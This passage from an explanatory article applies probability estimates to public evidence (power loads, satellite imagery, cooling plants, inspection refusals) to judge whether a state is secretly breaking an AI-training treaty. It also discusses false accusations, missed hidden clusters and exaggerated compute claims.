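The tracing in step 4 also affects the result. If the analyst had counted papers and hiring as two independent items, each with the same likelihoods, the final probability of a violation would have been 43% instead of 56%. The ministry could then have lowered the estimate further by arranging the same appearance in both.

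### What the 56% rests on

The weakest input is the 5% chance that a complying state would have such a load. The next table varies this chance and the starting probability of compliance, while keeping undisguised violations three times as likely as disguised ones at the start. Each cell gives the final probability of a violation.

| Starting probability of compliance | Innocent load appears 1% of the time | 5% of the time | 20% of the time |
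|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57% | 21% | 6% |
| 80% | 86% | 56% | 24% |
| 60% | 94% | 77% | 45% |

The estimated probability of a violation ranges from 6% to 94%, and an informed person could defend most of the inputs. With the original starting probabilities, it exceeds 50% only if fewer than about 6% of complying states would show such a load, and the analyst's estimate of 5% is barely below that threshold.

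The 5% is defensible here only because the analyst picked the province before he looked at its electricity. China had 633 large data centres in 2023, according to Hanso (2025). Suppose another country has 600, each with a 1% chance of leaving an unexplained load in the public figures. An analyst who searched the whole country would find at least one such load 99.8% of the time, even if the state were honest. The load would then be almost worthless as evidence, and the probability of a violation would stay near 11%.

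### What else could use 30 megawatts?

An electrical load that barely changes between day and night is typical of data centres, but many other users have one too, including cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

| Innocent explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
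| A cryptocurrency mine | The load drops when electricity becomes expensive |
| An ordinary cloud-computing centre | Customers in other countries rent its servers |
| A paper mill, chemical plant or chip factory | Raw materials arrive and products leave |
| A military base | Old satellite images show it in use before the agreement |
| An out-of-date customer list | Similar gaps appear in other provinces |

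More papers would not help much, but a sharper satellite image might. Large cooling towers beside a small building would be unusual, although cryptocurrency mines and cloud data centres need cooling too. Suppose the analyst has a 30% chance of finding a large cooling plant if the state is complying, 90% if it is violating without disguise and 50% if it is disguising a violation. Finding one would lower the probability of compliance from 44% to 24%, and finding none would raise it to 68%.

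The best next step is to look for an independent customer for whatever the site produces, such as a foreign paper merchant or a company that rents its servers. If the analyst would find one 70% of the time under compliance, 5% under an undisguised violation and 15% under a disguised one, finding one would raise the probability of compliance to 86%, and not finding one would lower it to 21%. A state could invent a customer, but one with staff, accounts and a warehouse in another country would be much harder to fake.

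### A missed cluster

Suppose the load had never appeared because the state was training its model on rented chips in another country. The analyst would then see normal papers, normal hiring and ordinary electricity use, and the same likelihoods would give a 94% probability of compliance.

Something similar may already have happened, though not in breach of any AI treaty. Fortune (2025) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia that March with hard drives of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government was checking the story. Epoch excludes this kind of computing from its smuggling estimates because US rules generally permit it. Neither satellite images of China nor Chinese electricity figures would have revealed the work in Malaysia.

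A state could also spread the work over many small sites at home. A thousand H100s divided into groups of 16 would fill 63 sites, each using about as much power as a small restaurant kitchen. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. MIRI also produced the draft treaty, so it has an interest in that conclusion. An analyst with only public sources should be less confident than MIRI. Underwater sites are another gap, since *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy they are to detect.

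If the analyst missed a hidden cluster, the states that kept their promise would go on limiting their own training while the violator gained a lead, and they might not find out until it used the finished system against them. The analyst's 94% could make this worse if a government took it as a reason to reduce its own intelligence work. He would do less harm by reporting that he found no sign of a cluster above 10 megawatts in one province, and that his search could not have detected chips abroad.

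### A false accusation

Suppose the load is real but belongs to a cryptocurrency mine, whose owner was evading tax and bribed someone at the utility to keep the mine off the customer list. The analyst was right that somebody was hiding something, but he publishes the 56% as a finding that the state has broken the treaty.

The state must either admit corruption at its utility or reject the charge without explanation, which will look like further evidence of guilt. Other signatories may then resume their own training, which would end the agreement over a violation that never took place. The state may also stop publishing electricity data, so the next analyst will have less to work with.

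Governments remember false accusations. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. The US government refused to apologise, and the affair caused resentment in China for years.

### What the evidence can justify

How sure the analyst needs to be depends on what he plans to do. If acting against a guilty state does an amount of good G, and acting against an innocent one does an amount of harm C, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above:

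C / (C + G)

A polite question does little harm. If C is 1 and G is 9, a probability of 10% is enough to justify asking it. For a public accusation, C might be 19 and G only 1, since inspectors could still catch the state later, and the threshold would be 95%. These values are also invented, but 56% is so far from both thresholds that fairly large changes to the values would not affect either decision.

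The analyst can therefore ask the utility who uses the power, publish the discrepancy together with its possible innocent explanations, and send his file to the treaty's inspectors and suggest that they request a visit. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After a good deal of diplomacy, the United States gained access, and in May 1999 its inspectors found empty tunnels, which settled a question that satellite images could not.

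A refusal to allow a visit should make the analyst more suspicious, but it is not proof of a violation. Suppose a complying state would refuse 20% of the time, perhaps because the site is military, while an undisguised violator would refuse 80% of the time and a disguised one 70%. A refusal would then raise the probability of a violation from 56% to 83%. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation, so that the parties would not have to argue about what it implied.

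Public evidence cannot show that the state has trained a forbidden model. Even if a cluster exists, nobody outside the building can see whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. The cluster's size would also be uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists reports that when Epoch estimated the power of Colossus from its cooling equipment, the range was about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. An unexplained power load also wouldn't show who ordered the work, so it would be a poor basis for sanctions on a particular ministry or company.

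Public evidence can show more when the rule concerns something people can count from above. Anyone who compared xAI's permit for 15 turbines in Memphis with an aerial photograph of 35 could see the violation. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

### When the state exaggerates

The same methods apply if the state announces that 50,000 home-made chips have trained a model to rival the world's best. Tech Buzz China examines a similar claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, using technical papers and supply-chain data to assess whether the Chinese company Meituan could have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of that size, as it claims. For the invented state, suppose the analyst starts with a 60% probability that the cluster is real. Press releases and papers would appear either way, so they don't change his estimate. He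 expects satellite images to show the cooling fans running 90% of the time if the cluster is real and 20% if the state has exaggerated. Running fans would raise the probability to 87%, and idle ones would lower it to 16%. Idle fans are the suspicious sign here, but an analyst used to looking for hidden clusters might wrongly conclude from them that the real one was somewhere else. If he believed an exaggerated announcement, rival governments might abandon their own limits to compete with a cluster that was only half full. He might also embarrass himself by calling the claim a fraud when the cluster was merely late, as Ajman was, so he should check the fans again in six months before making that accusation.
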